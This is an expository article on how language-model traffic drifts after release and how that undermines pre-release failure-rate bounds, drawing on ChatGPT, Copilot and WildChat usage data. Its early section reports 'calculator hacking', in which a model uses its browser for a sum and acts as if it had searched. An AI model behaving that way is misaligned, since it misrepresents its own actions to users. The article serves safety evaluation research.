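# How Language Model Traffic Changes After Release, and How Long Safety Test Results Stay Valid

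## What a failure-rate bound says, and how a change in traffic undoes it

Before releasing a large language model, a company usually runs it on a set of prompts (the inputs a user might send) and counts the unacceptable replies. From that count, the company can calculate an upper limit on how often the model will misbehave in public use, but the limit holds only for requests like those in the test. After release, the requests change as new people sign up, existing users find other things to ask for, and the company adds features, so the test eventually stops representing how people use the model.

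*Traffic* means all the requests a released model receives over a stated period. A *failure* is a response or action that is unacceptable under a stated safety criterion, and the *failure rate* is the share of requests that end in one. (One can also count failures per session, and a long session gives the model more chances to fail.) A *failure-rate bound* is an upper limit on the failure rate, computed from a finite test and stated with a confidence level.

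The criterion for a failure can be quite concrete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of failure in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, using a second model, the grader, to label replies according to fixed instructions for each kind. The kinds include forbidden content and dishonest conduct. In "calculator hacking", for instance, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had run a search. The grader found this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from one recent model, GPT-5.4. Other kinds are far rarer or far more common. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports rates that span four orders of magnitude, so a bound has to be stated for a particular kind of failure.

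### The bound from a test without failures

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from the traffic, and the model has the same unknown probability p of failing on each draw. The chance that it gets through the whole test without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean result would be a surprising piece of luck. The tester picks a threshold for "surprising", conventionally 5%, and looks for the value of p at which a clean result would be exactly that lucky:

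(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A handier version comes from taking logarithms of both sides, which gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If none of 30,000 test prompts produces a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

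Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and reminded them that a complication absent from a series may still happen. Engineers use the same equation with stricter thresholds. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that 4,602 failure-free trials of a safety system therefore support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. Sheahan and Carroll apply the arithmetic to language models in reverse, calculating that a failure with a rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

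The "95%" describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, a tester who runs 30,000 random prompts will see no failures, and so wrongly claim that the rate is within the limit, at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that this particular model has a 95% probability of being under the limit. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate, made before the test, of how likely different failure rates were.

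Even a true bound on the failure rate may allow a lot of harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures supports only a bound of 3 failures in 1,000. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that handles a billion requests a day fails 100,000 times daily.

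### What the bound assumes

The equation holds only if the testing meets conditions listed in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, discuss these conditions for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The test cases must have the same distribution as the demands the system meets in operation, the runs must be independent, some mechanism must detect every failure, and the test must comprise more than 100 cases and produce no failures. At the British power station Sizewell B, engineers tested the shutdown software on 5,000 simulated emergencies. Such a test supports a bound only if each type of emergency appears about as often as it would in real life.

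A failure-rate bound is easier to justify for a reactor's shutdown software because its designers can list the emergencies, the software restarts from the same state after each one, and anyone can see whether the reactor shut down. These conditions are all less likely to hold for a language model. A grader may overlook a deceptive answer, and 30,000 prompts, many of them near-copies, from a few hundred people carry less information than 30,000 independent ones.

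The test setting may also differ from the live one. Before GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues had it write the next reply in real conversations with an older model, and predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000. The live rate was 21 times higher. To find out why, they ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of stored conversations, one from its predecessor's traffic and one from its own. The model and test setting were the same for both sets, so any gap between the results had to come from the traffic. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test and live settings. With a perfect copy of the live setting, the worst remaining error across all 20 kinds of failure would have been a factor of about 2.5.

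That effect is modest, but it covers only the step from one model to the next within a single product. The same researchers expect new applications, world events, new outside tools and seasonal habits to change the traffic, and they caution against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Jones and colleagues' method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution, and they note that data from a trial release narrows the gap between the two but doesn't address shifts over time. Unlike an improvement to a grader or a test setting, which a developer can keep, the match between test prompts and traffic can decay even when nobody changes anything.

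### Shares, rates and three ways to change the total

To see how the decay works, divide the traffic into categories that do not overlap, such as coding, homework help and medical questions. Write sᵢ for category i's share of all requests and fᵢ for the failure rate inside it. The overall failure rate r is the sum of share times rate:

r = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₘfₘ

Bishop and Povyakalo use the same weighted average for types of reactor emergency. The shares together make up the *task mix*. If a prime marks the values at a later date, simple rearrangement splits the change in the overall rate into two parts:

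r′ − r = Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ) fᵢ + Σ s′ᵢ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of *mix shift*, in which category shares change while the failure rate inside each category stays the same. The second sum covers every change in the category failure rates. These rates can change because requests in a category become more or less likely to cause a failure, which is *within-category change*, or because the developer has altered the model, its standing instructions or its filters, so that identical requests now get different replies. Mix shift and within-category change are both forms of *drift*, a change over time in the traffic itself. The developer's changes are not drift, and a tester can isolate their effect by running the old and new versions on the same stored prompts.

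Whether a change in traffic counts as mix shift or within-category change depends on how finely the analyst divides the categories. Suppose some of the people who ask for code move from school exercises to tools for breaking into networks. This is within-category change if both fall under "coding", whose share of traffic stays the same while its requests become riskier, but it is mix shift if the two are separate categories. If every distinct request were its own category, a fixed model would have a fixed chance of failing on each, and all drift would be mix shift. Statisticians often work at that level. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different outcomes for the same input. Its example is a model that predicts employment, trained on people in one American state and used in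 another. Usage data come in coarser categories, so both kinds of drift remain possible.

### An example with two categories

Take a model whose traffic has two categories. In category A it fails on 1 request in 100,000. In category B, which might be questions on some hazardous subject, it fails on 2 in 1,000, two hundred times as often. At the time of the test B makes up 2% of traffic. The overall rate is then

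0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.002 ≈ 0.00005,

or about 5 in 100,000. A test of 30,000 prompts drawn from this traffic comes back clean about 22% of the time. Say that this is one of those times. The developer announces a bound of 1 in 10,000, and the announcement is true, with a factor of two to spare.

Over the following months B grows to 8% of traffic, and nobody touches the model.

| B's share of traffic | Failures per 100,000 from A | Failures per 100,000 from B | Total per 100,000 | Chance that 30,000 prompts show no failure |
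|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 22% |
| 4.5% | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 5% |
| 8% | 0.9 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 0.6% |

The overall rate passed the announced limit of 10 in 100,000 when B's share of traffic rose above 4.5%, and it is now about 17 in 100,000. A fresh test on the new traffic would almost certainly have found a failure, but the release documents still report the old result. A change within category B could have raised the rate just as much. If B had stayed at 2% of traffic but its requests had become four times as likely to cause a failure, the overall rate would also have been about 17 in 100,000. To tell which change happened, someone has to sort the requests by category as well as count the failures.

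The developer in this example does not know the failure rate in each category. It has only a test that found no failures and, if it keeps records, the old and new traffic shares. Bishop and Povyakalo show that if the failure rate within each category stays constant, the bound grows at most by the largest ratio of new share to tested share. B's share rose from 2% to 8%, a ratio of four, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. This is pessimistic (the true rate is 1.7 in 10,000) because the test doesn't show which category the failures are in, so the bound has to allow for all of them being in the category that grew most.

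Under this rule, the bound grows most when a rare category becomes more common. In the two researchers' example, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five types of demand, and one type accounts for six of them. If that type's share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the bound grows about fortyfold. The researchers propose running 300 extra tests of each type in advance, which increases the total by half and keeps the original bound intact for any type that grows by up to ten percentage points.

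The same remedy would have helped with category B. A random sample of 30,000 prompts contains only about 600 from B, and if none of those fail, the rule of three supports a bound of only 1 in 200 for B alone. (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists make the same calculation for patients of one age group or sex.) Testing another 1,800 prompts from B without a failure would have kept the overall bound valid up to a B share of 8% of traffic. But at B's true failure rate, 2,400 prompts would all pass less than 1% of the time, so the developer would very probably have found the problem before release.

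No such calculation works for a category that was missing from the test. Without test results for that category, we can't rule out that the model fails on every request in it, so the bound has to rise by the category's full share of traffic. If a new feature attracts 1 in 1,000 requests, a bound of 1 in 10,000 rises to about 11 in 10,000.

### Where evidence of drift comes from

Records of real traffic can show whether shares move this much in practice, but each available kind has different gaps. Public conversation logs contain full text, so outsiders can sort the requests, or run a new model on them and count its failures, but the people in them are volunteers. The best known, WildChat, gave free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to have their chats published. It includes dates and identifies users by scrambled network addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*,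 compared it with Microsoft's private Copilot logs and found that WildChat had far too many expert users and automated batches of prompts. Sheahan and Carroll could use it to predict ordinary chat failures fairly well, but failures tied to long tasks with tools much less well. LMSYS-Chat-1M, also widely used, has neither dates nor user identifiers (*RAW*, 2026), so it cannot show change over time. The newer ShareChat runs to October 2025 and, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), consists of conversations that users of five assistants shared publicly. Developers' own usage reports draw on far larger private records, but readers see only totals, in categories the company chose; *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent reports leave out erotic content entirely. Public logs and developers' reports cannot simply be joined into one series, because WildChat and OpenAI's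 published figures may differ in period, users and method of classification (*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, 2026). Router metadata come from services that pass requests on to many companies' models. For OpenRouter, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, had the time, model, length and tool use of billions of requests, but no text; task labels exist for about 0.25% of prompts, and only since May 2025. Usage totals and router metadata can supply the shares in the sum above, but not the failure rates within each category, which must come from other sources.

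## ChatGPT's individual users, 2022 to 2026: who they are and what they ask

ChatGPT has the longest public record of how an assistant's traffic changes. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and by July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes that period using OpenAI's own message records. OpenAI's public dataset, Signals, continues the record with monthly figures from July 2024 to September 2026. Over these years, women went from a small minority of users to a slight majority, judging by first names, and the shares of users over 35 and users of languages other than English grew. Work-related messages fell from about half of all messages to about a third.

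### How the 2025 study sorted messages

*What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, reports that the messages came from more than 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and July 2025. Software removed names and other personal details, and a language model then categorized each message. The researchers did not read any messages themselves. To measure what people asked for, they chose conversations at random and picked one random message from each, so long conversations counted the same as short ones.

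The researchers classified one message at a time, giving the model up to ten earlier messages as context. A single message is often hard to interpret, since "make it shorter" could refer to a love letter or a sales report. Whole conversations are also hard to classify, because some people keep one going indefinitely and jump between subjects. One classifier labeled whether the message was likely to be part of someone's job. Its instructions include rewriting a complaint to human resources as an example of work, and asking whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. Another classifier assigned the message to one of 24 topics, which the researchers merged into a few broad groups. "Practical guidance" covers how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, and health and fitness. "Seeking information" covers facts, products and recipes. "Writing" covers drafting, editing and translation,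 and "technical help" covers programming, mathematics and data analysis.

The researchers checked the classifiers against human judgments of conversations from WildChat, the public chat log. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review, objects that they used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other. This is a fair objection to the exact percentages. An accuracy figure measured on 149 conversations has a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points, and WildChat's users are not typical of ChatGPT's. It is a weaker objection to the trends. Suppose the classifier mislabels a fraction a of work messages as non-work, and a fraction b of non-work messages as work. If the true non-work share is s, the measured share is

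m = (1 − b)s + a(1 − s) = a + (1 − a − b)s.

The measured share therefore changes by (1 − a − b) times the change in the true share. With 10% errors in each direction, a true rise of 25 points would be measured as a rise of 20. As long as its error rates stay the same, an imperfect classifier makes a trend look smaller than it is and cannot create one. The error rates could change, though, for instance if newer users write in languages that the classifier handles badly.

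The study covers only adults who were logged in to consumer accounts. It excludes business and education accounts, users who said they were under 18, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. Sherwood News adds that it also excludes users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

### From work to everything else

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages multiplied by 3.4 over that year, while other messages multiplied by 8. Together, these figures imply that total traffic grew almost sixfold, so a model with a constant failure rate would have produced almost six times as many failures at the end of the year as at the start.

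The topics people asked about also changed. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24% between mid-2024 and mid-2025, while information seeking rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help fell from nearly 12% to 5%, although the number of technical requests more than doubled because total traffic grew so much. Practical guidance made up around 29% of messages.

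If failure rates within topics held steady, then by Bishop and Povyakalo's rule this shift could have raised a failure-rate bound by at most the largest factor by which any topic's share grew. Leaving aside images, which are a special case, the share of information seeking grew the most, by a factor of 24/14, or about 1.7. A bound of 1 in 10,000 from mid-2024 would then have become at worst 1.7 in 10,000 a year later.

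That is a mild result, but OpenAI chose these topics to describe how people use the product, and they are a poor guide to where a model fails. Health questions are grouped with homework and car repairs under practical guidance, which could have stayed at 29% even if health questions had doubled while homework shrank. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, and games and role play 0.4%, so either could have multiplied without changing the broad topic shares much. Someone worried about medical errors or emotional dependence would need the 24 narrow topics, and preferably finer ones.

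### Who joined

OpenAI does not ask users for their gender, so researchers estimated it by comparing first names with lists of typically masculine and feminine names. About 80% of the early adopters they could classify had masculine names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the share with feminine names reached 37% by January 2024 and 52% by July 2025. Feminine names were still the majority in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

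Name matching leaves out people whose names are common to both sexes, because for the Signals data OpenAI accepts a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender. It also works better in some countries than in others. Still, these weaknesses can't explain a rise from 20% to 52% unless the people with unclassifiable names changed in a very strange way. The worldwide figure also combines countries that differ widely. In Brazil and Poland, users with feminine names send clearly more messages than those with masculine names, while in Pakistan and Bangladesh they send clearly fewer.

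The age mix of users changed later and less. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages in the 2025 study. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country in the year to mid-2026, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. The share fell in parts of Southeast Asia, including Singapore. These figures cover only users who told OpenAI their age, some of whom presumably gave a false one.

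Geography and language matter more for safety testing. By May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though percentage growth looks larger when it starts from a small base. The user base has also changed. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the biggest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023.

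Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in describing its product as popular with everyone. Survey evidence from outside the company supports the finding that adoption was fast. In 2024, David Deming, the Harvard economist who later co-wrote the ChatGPT study, and two other researchers surveyed Americans about AI, using the design of the US government's monthly labour survey. About 35% to 40% of people said they used it. In OpenAI's *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025), a recorded discussion, Deming recalls that he distrusted the number and tried reordering the answers, but the result persisted. The survey covered only one country and asked about AI tools in general, so it can't confirm the shift in the gender of ChatGPT's users or the move away from work use.

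### Whether the newcomers explain the change

The study's cohort analysis suggests that the arrival of many new users with different needs does not explain most of the change in task mix. A developer who updated a test by sampling prompts from recent sign-ups would therefore probably miss most of that change.

The researchers grouped users by when they signed up and tracked the non-work share of each cohort's messages. Even the early cohorts moved towards non-work use. More than two thirds of the overall growth in non-work use came from changes within cohorts, and the rest came from changes in the mix of cohorts. If we apply that fraction to the rise from 53% to 73%, at least 13 of the 20 percentage points came from existing cohorts changing what they asked for. The calculation is the same as the one for failures in the previous section, with cohorts in place of topics and non-work messages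 in place of failures.

The change in users' gender can explain only part of the fall in technical help's share of requests. Users with masculine names were more likely to ask for technical help, and their share of users with classifiable names fell from 63% in January 2024 to 48% in July 2025. Even if they had sent every technical request, that change alone would have reduced technical help's share by about a quarter. The share actually fell by more than half, and in a shorter time.

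So traffic from existing users changed, though that can happen without any individual forming new habits. If some people who used ChatGPT for their jobs moved to an employer-paid account or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, neither of which appears in the data, the share of work messages in their cohort would fall even if everyone who remained behaved as before. OpenAI says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ordinary chat. Such switching can't fully explain the shift away from work, since work messages on individual accounts more than tripled in the year to June 2025, but it probably makes the shift look larger than it was across all of OpenAI's products.

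Cohort data also can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of the date. Someone who joined in June 2024 had a year's practice by June 2025, but also had a better model with more features. If the improved product made everyone ask for more recipes, recipe requests would rise in every cohort at once, and the rise would look just like people gradually discovering new uses.

More recent figures on individual users have the same problem. OpenAI followed a 0.1% sample of people who opened accounts between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than in their first 28 days, and they had tried twice as many of the 53 kinds of task a classifier could recognise. The task count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and a task someone tries only once in January still counts in May.

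The six-month figures also depend on a narrow group of people who joined in autumn. OpenAI's data stop at the end of May 2026, so anyone who joined after November had not yet reached six months. The group reached that mark in spring, shortly after OpenAI released a new image generator in April, so some of the extra activity may be due to the season or the new feature.

Even with those reservations, the result is a reason to draw test prompts from old accounts as well as new ones. About half of the kinds of task a typical user has tried by the six-month mark did not appear in that user's first month. Most of these tasks are new only to that user, since others were already asking for them, so a test with prompts from accounts of all ages would include them. Microsoft's Copilot records, discussed next, suggest that traffic changes more because new users arrive than because existing users change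 their habits.

### What happened after mid-2025

Work makes up 32.2% of messages from individual accounts in the latest Signals figures, down from 51.6% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). If the trends of 2024 and 2025 had continued, work would have almost vanished from these accounts by now. The latest share is also higher than the 27% that the 2025 study found for June 2025, which might suggest that work's share has risen since then.

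However, the two series are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that Signals samples messages directly, whereas the study sampled conversations first, so long conversations count for more in Signals and the reported shares differ. Changes over time should therefore be measured within each series.

| Share of messages | Study, mid-2024 | Study, mid-2025 | Signals, start of series | Signals, September 2026 |
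|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 47% | 27% | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | – | about 20% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | – | 4.6% |

The recent figures for writing and technical help come from Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, which calls the technical category "coding help". Work's share fell 20 points in the one year the study covers and 19 points in just over two years of Signals data. Writing's share fell 12 points in the study and about 13 over the whole Signals period. If Signals recorded similar falls in the year that both cover, almost none of its decline came in the fourteen months that followed, and the move away from work and writing seems to have nearly stopped.

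Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that information seeking makes up one message in five, about the same share as writing, and that it has increased less than earlier data had shown. The smaller increase is hard to interpret. Some people may have gone back to ordinary web search, or the new sampling may give less weight to quick factual questions because they come in short conversations. Practical guidance is now the largest group at 28.1%, close to its earlier share. Images and other media have kept growing and reached 7.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

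Sampling error is small in these comparisons. The first release of Signals used 100,000 messages a month, so a share near 30% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI also adds a little random noise to protect privacy. Changes in the sampling method and the classifier are a much bigger concern than either.

Some of OpenAI's commentary suggests a bigger recent change in ChatGPT use than its data support. *From asking to doing* says that people are moving from asking ChatGPT questions to having it complete tasks. Its evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to complete tasks at work as outside work. This compares use in two settings at the same time, so it doesn't show a change in either. The 2025 study found the opposite trend, with questions and tasks about equally common in mid-2024 and questions more common a year later.

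The requests within a category can also change while the category's total stays stable. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that among work messages in the United States, requests for help with giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. OpenAI lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing uses at work in early 2026. Patient notes and marketing emails both count as work, but a detail made up by the model can do more damage in a patient's notes.

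### Which of these changes could affect safety

Without failure rates to go with the Signals figures, one can only reason about which changes are likely to matter.

Of the large changes, the change in language could most plausibly affect the failure rate. If a developer has taught a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly with English examples, it may refuse less reliably in Burmese. But a broad change in language has a limited effect on the overall failure rate unless the rates in different languages are very far apart. If a model fails three times as often in other languages as in English, and their share of requests rises from 45% to 55%, the overall failure rate rises by only 11%. A language that few people use could matter more if the model fails very often in it, like category B in the earlier example, and an average over all non-English users would hide this.

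Similarly, an ageing user base might well ask more about medicines, symptoms and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can injure someone. Health questions could also change without becoming more numerous, if the people asking them are more often ill or taking several medicines at once. This would be within-category change, as described in the previous section.

Whether a reply counts as a failure may depend on the user's age. A romantic role play that is acceptable for an adult is plainly unacceptable for a child of thirteen. The published data can't show whether traffic from minors is growing, because OpenAI excludes everyone who gives an age under 18 from the sample. Children who claim to be adults are counted as adults.

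Signals also excludes Codex and company accounts, and with them much of the traffic in which a model acts on files and software, where a failure may delete a database. It leaves out deleted conversations and messages from users whose accounts OpenAI has banned, too. Leaving these out is reasonable in a study of how ordinary people use a chatbot, but safety tests drawn from the same sample would miss some of the people most likely to have tried to make the model misbehave.

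## Bing Copilot and WildChat: whether people change or new people arrive

An assistant's traffic can change because existing users start asking for different things, or because new users arrive who want different things. In ChatGPT's records, most of the move away from work happened within existing cohorts. The records of Bing Copilot, the assistant attached to Microsoft's search engine, suggest that new users drove the change there, because traffic changed a great deal in six months while individual users' requests hardly changed.

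### Six months of Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson began with conversations from Copilot's English-language interface between January and September 2024. They wanted to follow people from their first conversation, but the records didn't mark it. So they dropped everyone who had used Copilot between January and March, and assumed that most people who appeared from April on were new.

From what remained, they drew two samples. The first held about 1,000 random conversations from each day between April 1 and September 30, to show how overall traffic was changing. The second held the histories of 11,905 users over the same months. A random sample of users would have been mostly people who came once or twice, so they took about 250 people who had used Copilot on exactly one day, 250 who had used it on two, and so on up to 50 or more. A language model then assigned each conversation one of nine purposes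 and one of thirty subjects. For comparison, the researchers repeated the analysis on conversations up to August 2024 from WildChat-4.8M, a larger release of the public chat log.

| Purpose of conversation | Copilot, early April 2024 | Copilot, late September 2024 | WildChat, start (2023) | WildChat, end (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
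| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| Reaching a website | 5.3% | 1.7% | almost none | almost none |

Gathering information means research, such as comparing several products, while someone who types "facebook" into Copilot is trying to reach a website. By the end of the period, Copilot users also sent about 1.5 times as many messages per conversation, and their sentences had lengthened by a similar factor.

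Of the four purposes in the table, text generation grew the most, by a factor of 1.9. Under Bishop and Povyakalo's rule, a failure-rate bound from early April could have nearly doubled by late September, ignoring the five purposes not in the table. The corresponding factor for ChatGPT's broad topics was 1.7 over a full year. Conversations also got longer, which would have raised the failure rate per session by roughly half.

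### How little individual users changed

For each person in the second sample, the researchers put the days of use in order, divided them into quarters and compared the first with the last. Sentences grew 6% to 10% longer. Changes in the traffic as a whole were about three times as large as the changes in individuals, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. People who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days sent fewer messages per conversation over time, even though conversations in general got longer, so that group at least can't have caused the overall rise.

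The number of different purposes and subjects users brought to Copilot also fell by 10% to 30% between the first quarter of their history and the last. The people who went on to use Copilot most were already writing more complex messages and asking for more professional help in their first conversations, so light users were not growing into heavy ones.

If individuals barely changed, newcomers must have differed from earlier users. To check this, the researchers took people who had used Copilot on only one to four days, and so had little time to change, and grouped them by the date of their first conversation. Those who started later differed from those who started in April, in the same directions that the overall traffic had shifted.

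That check matters a lot because the daily sample would have drifted towards heavy users' requests even if every month's newcomers had been alike. The sample leaves out everyone seen before April, so nearly all its early conversations come from first-time visitors. By September it also includes people who joined in spring and kept coming back, and they are disproportionately heavy users.

Comparing people with the same few days of use removes most of this problem, but not all of it, because the records stop on September 30. Someone who joined in mid-September and then used Copilot every day for a year may still count as a four-day user, so the late arrivals include some future heavy users. Most people use Copilot on only a few days, so this probably exaggerates the effect of newcomers rather than creating it. Some apparent newcomers may be regular users who cleared their cookies, since Microsoft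 recognises people by their account or a browser cookie.

Individual users could also have changed in opposite directions without moving the averages. This matters less for a failure-rate bound, because the task mix stays the same if one user switches from recipes to programming and another does the reverse.

### Why the ChatGPT and Copilot results differ

The difference from the cohort result of Chatterji and colleagues may come from the product. Early Copilot traffic looked like search-engine traffic, and later arrivals may have heard they could do more with it. This is plausible, but neither study tests it.

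The difference in period does not explain much by itself. ChatGPT's figures run from June 2024 to June 2025, overlapping with Copilot's for four months and then continuing, so users had longer to change. But ChatGPT's traffic also grew almost sixfold in that year, which should have increased the influence of newcomers too.

A better explanation is that the Copilot comparison gives each user in a group the same weight, whereas ChatGPT's cohort figures count messages. In a cohort of two people, one might send ten work messages a day and the other ten personal messages. If the second person starts sending forty, the non-work share of the cohort's messages rises from 50% to 80%, though neither person has asked for anything new. ChatGPT's method would record a large change within the cohort, and Copilot's would record none. Counting messages is right for a failure-rate bound, because the model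 can fail on each message, but counting users is right for learning whether people's habits change.

The two studies also use different categories. In the Copilot study, looking up a tax rule for an employer and looking up a football score both count as "looking up a fact", so a user could move entirely from work to leisure without changing category. The Copilot study followed nobody for more than six months, while some of the ChatGPT cohorts had been using ChatGPT since its first year, so a habit that takes a year to change would show up only in the ChatGPT figures.

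So the two results can both be true. A study would have to follow the same people over time to show whether individual ChatGPT users changed their habits.

### Following the same people

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, did this without OpenAI's help. European data-protection law gives people a right to the data a company holds about them, so the researchers paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their histories and donate them. The donors, about half of them American, supplied 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

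To measure how varied each person's topics were, the researchers used Shannon diversity,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the person's conversations on topic i. The index is zero for someone who sticks to one topic, and it rises with the number of topics and with how evenly the person divides conversations among them. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025, equivalent to going from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5.

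Some of the growing topics were sensitive. Conversations with GPT-4o were a third more likely to be about health than those with the older GPT-3.5, and a fifth more likely to be about mental health. The share of role play almost tripled, and the share of programming halved. The proportion of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%.

These donors are not typical users, because each needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT for one purpose and left. Measured diversity also tends to rise when people use the product more, since someone with three conversations in a month can't score above ln 3, or about 1.1, however varied those conversations are. With so few donors, a handful of keen role players could also shift the topic shares. Even so, the donated histories are decent evidence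 that committed ChatGPT users broadened what they asked for, unlike Copilot's heavy users, who narrowed it.

ChatGPT itself seems to have caused some of the change. Users took up a suggestion from the model in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and in almost 50% afterwards. When a model ends its answers with offers to do more, those offers partly determine what users ask next. A developer who runs a new model on stored prompts from the old one will miss this effect, because users wrote those prompts in reply to the old model's suggestions.

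People seem to settle into ways of phrasing requests much faster than they settle on what to ask for. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) separates what WildChat users asked for from the words around the request, such as "can you" or "I need". Among 2,032 regular users, the average number of ways of phrasing a request levelled off at two to four within about five sessions, while the number of different requests kept rising by about two for every three sessions. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. When GPT-4 arrived, people who switched to it began to experiment with their phrasing again.

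A steady supply of new requests doesn't prove that people's uses keep broadening. Someone who cooks a new dish every week makes a new request each time, but always for a recipe. Copilot users could likewise keep asking new questions while covering fewer purposes and subjects.

Zhu and colleagues also found that users did not converge on a common way of phrasing requests. Phrasing differed more between two users than between one user's sessions, which is another reason to take test prompts from many people rather than a few.

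Fast-forming habits also make it harder to tell whether people learn to write prompts differently. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were less polite and more often left the requested action unstated, and Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users had learned how much the model could infer. They may have, but the two samples came from different people, so the same difference would appear if everyone from 2023 had kept their old habits and the newcomers of 2025 had formed terser ones in their first week.

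### WildChat as a record of change

Much of what outsiders know about changing use comes from WildChat, a dataset of conversations with two free chatbots. Ai2, the research institute that built the dataset, put the chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and let people use them without an account. Ai2 warns that the site mainly attracts developers and people in IT, and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a service that requires registration.

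WildChat users differ greatly from ordinary users. Even among the least active users, programming accounts for 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing accounts for 21.6% and 3.5%. The trends don't always match either. As the table shows, information gathering fell by half in WildChat but rose by half in Copilot.

A more serious problem for measuring drift is that many of the conversations come from software, presumably because a few programmers had found a free way to run their products. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if it was one of at least 100 in the dataset that began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The most common, with about 200,000 copies, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for players of an online game. Others are for translating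 recipes or checking whether a text is a job advertisement.

Nine of the ten most common templates appear in bursts after September 2024, which is why the researchers stopped their own analysis there. The tenth is a request for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, had already identified a cluster of such requests. The earlier data therefore contain automated traffic too, although removing the templates made little difference to the trends up to the cutoff. After the cutoff, removing them cuts the bursts by more than half but still leaves far too many conversations.

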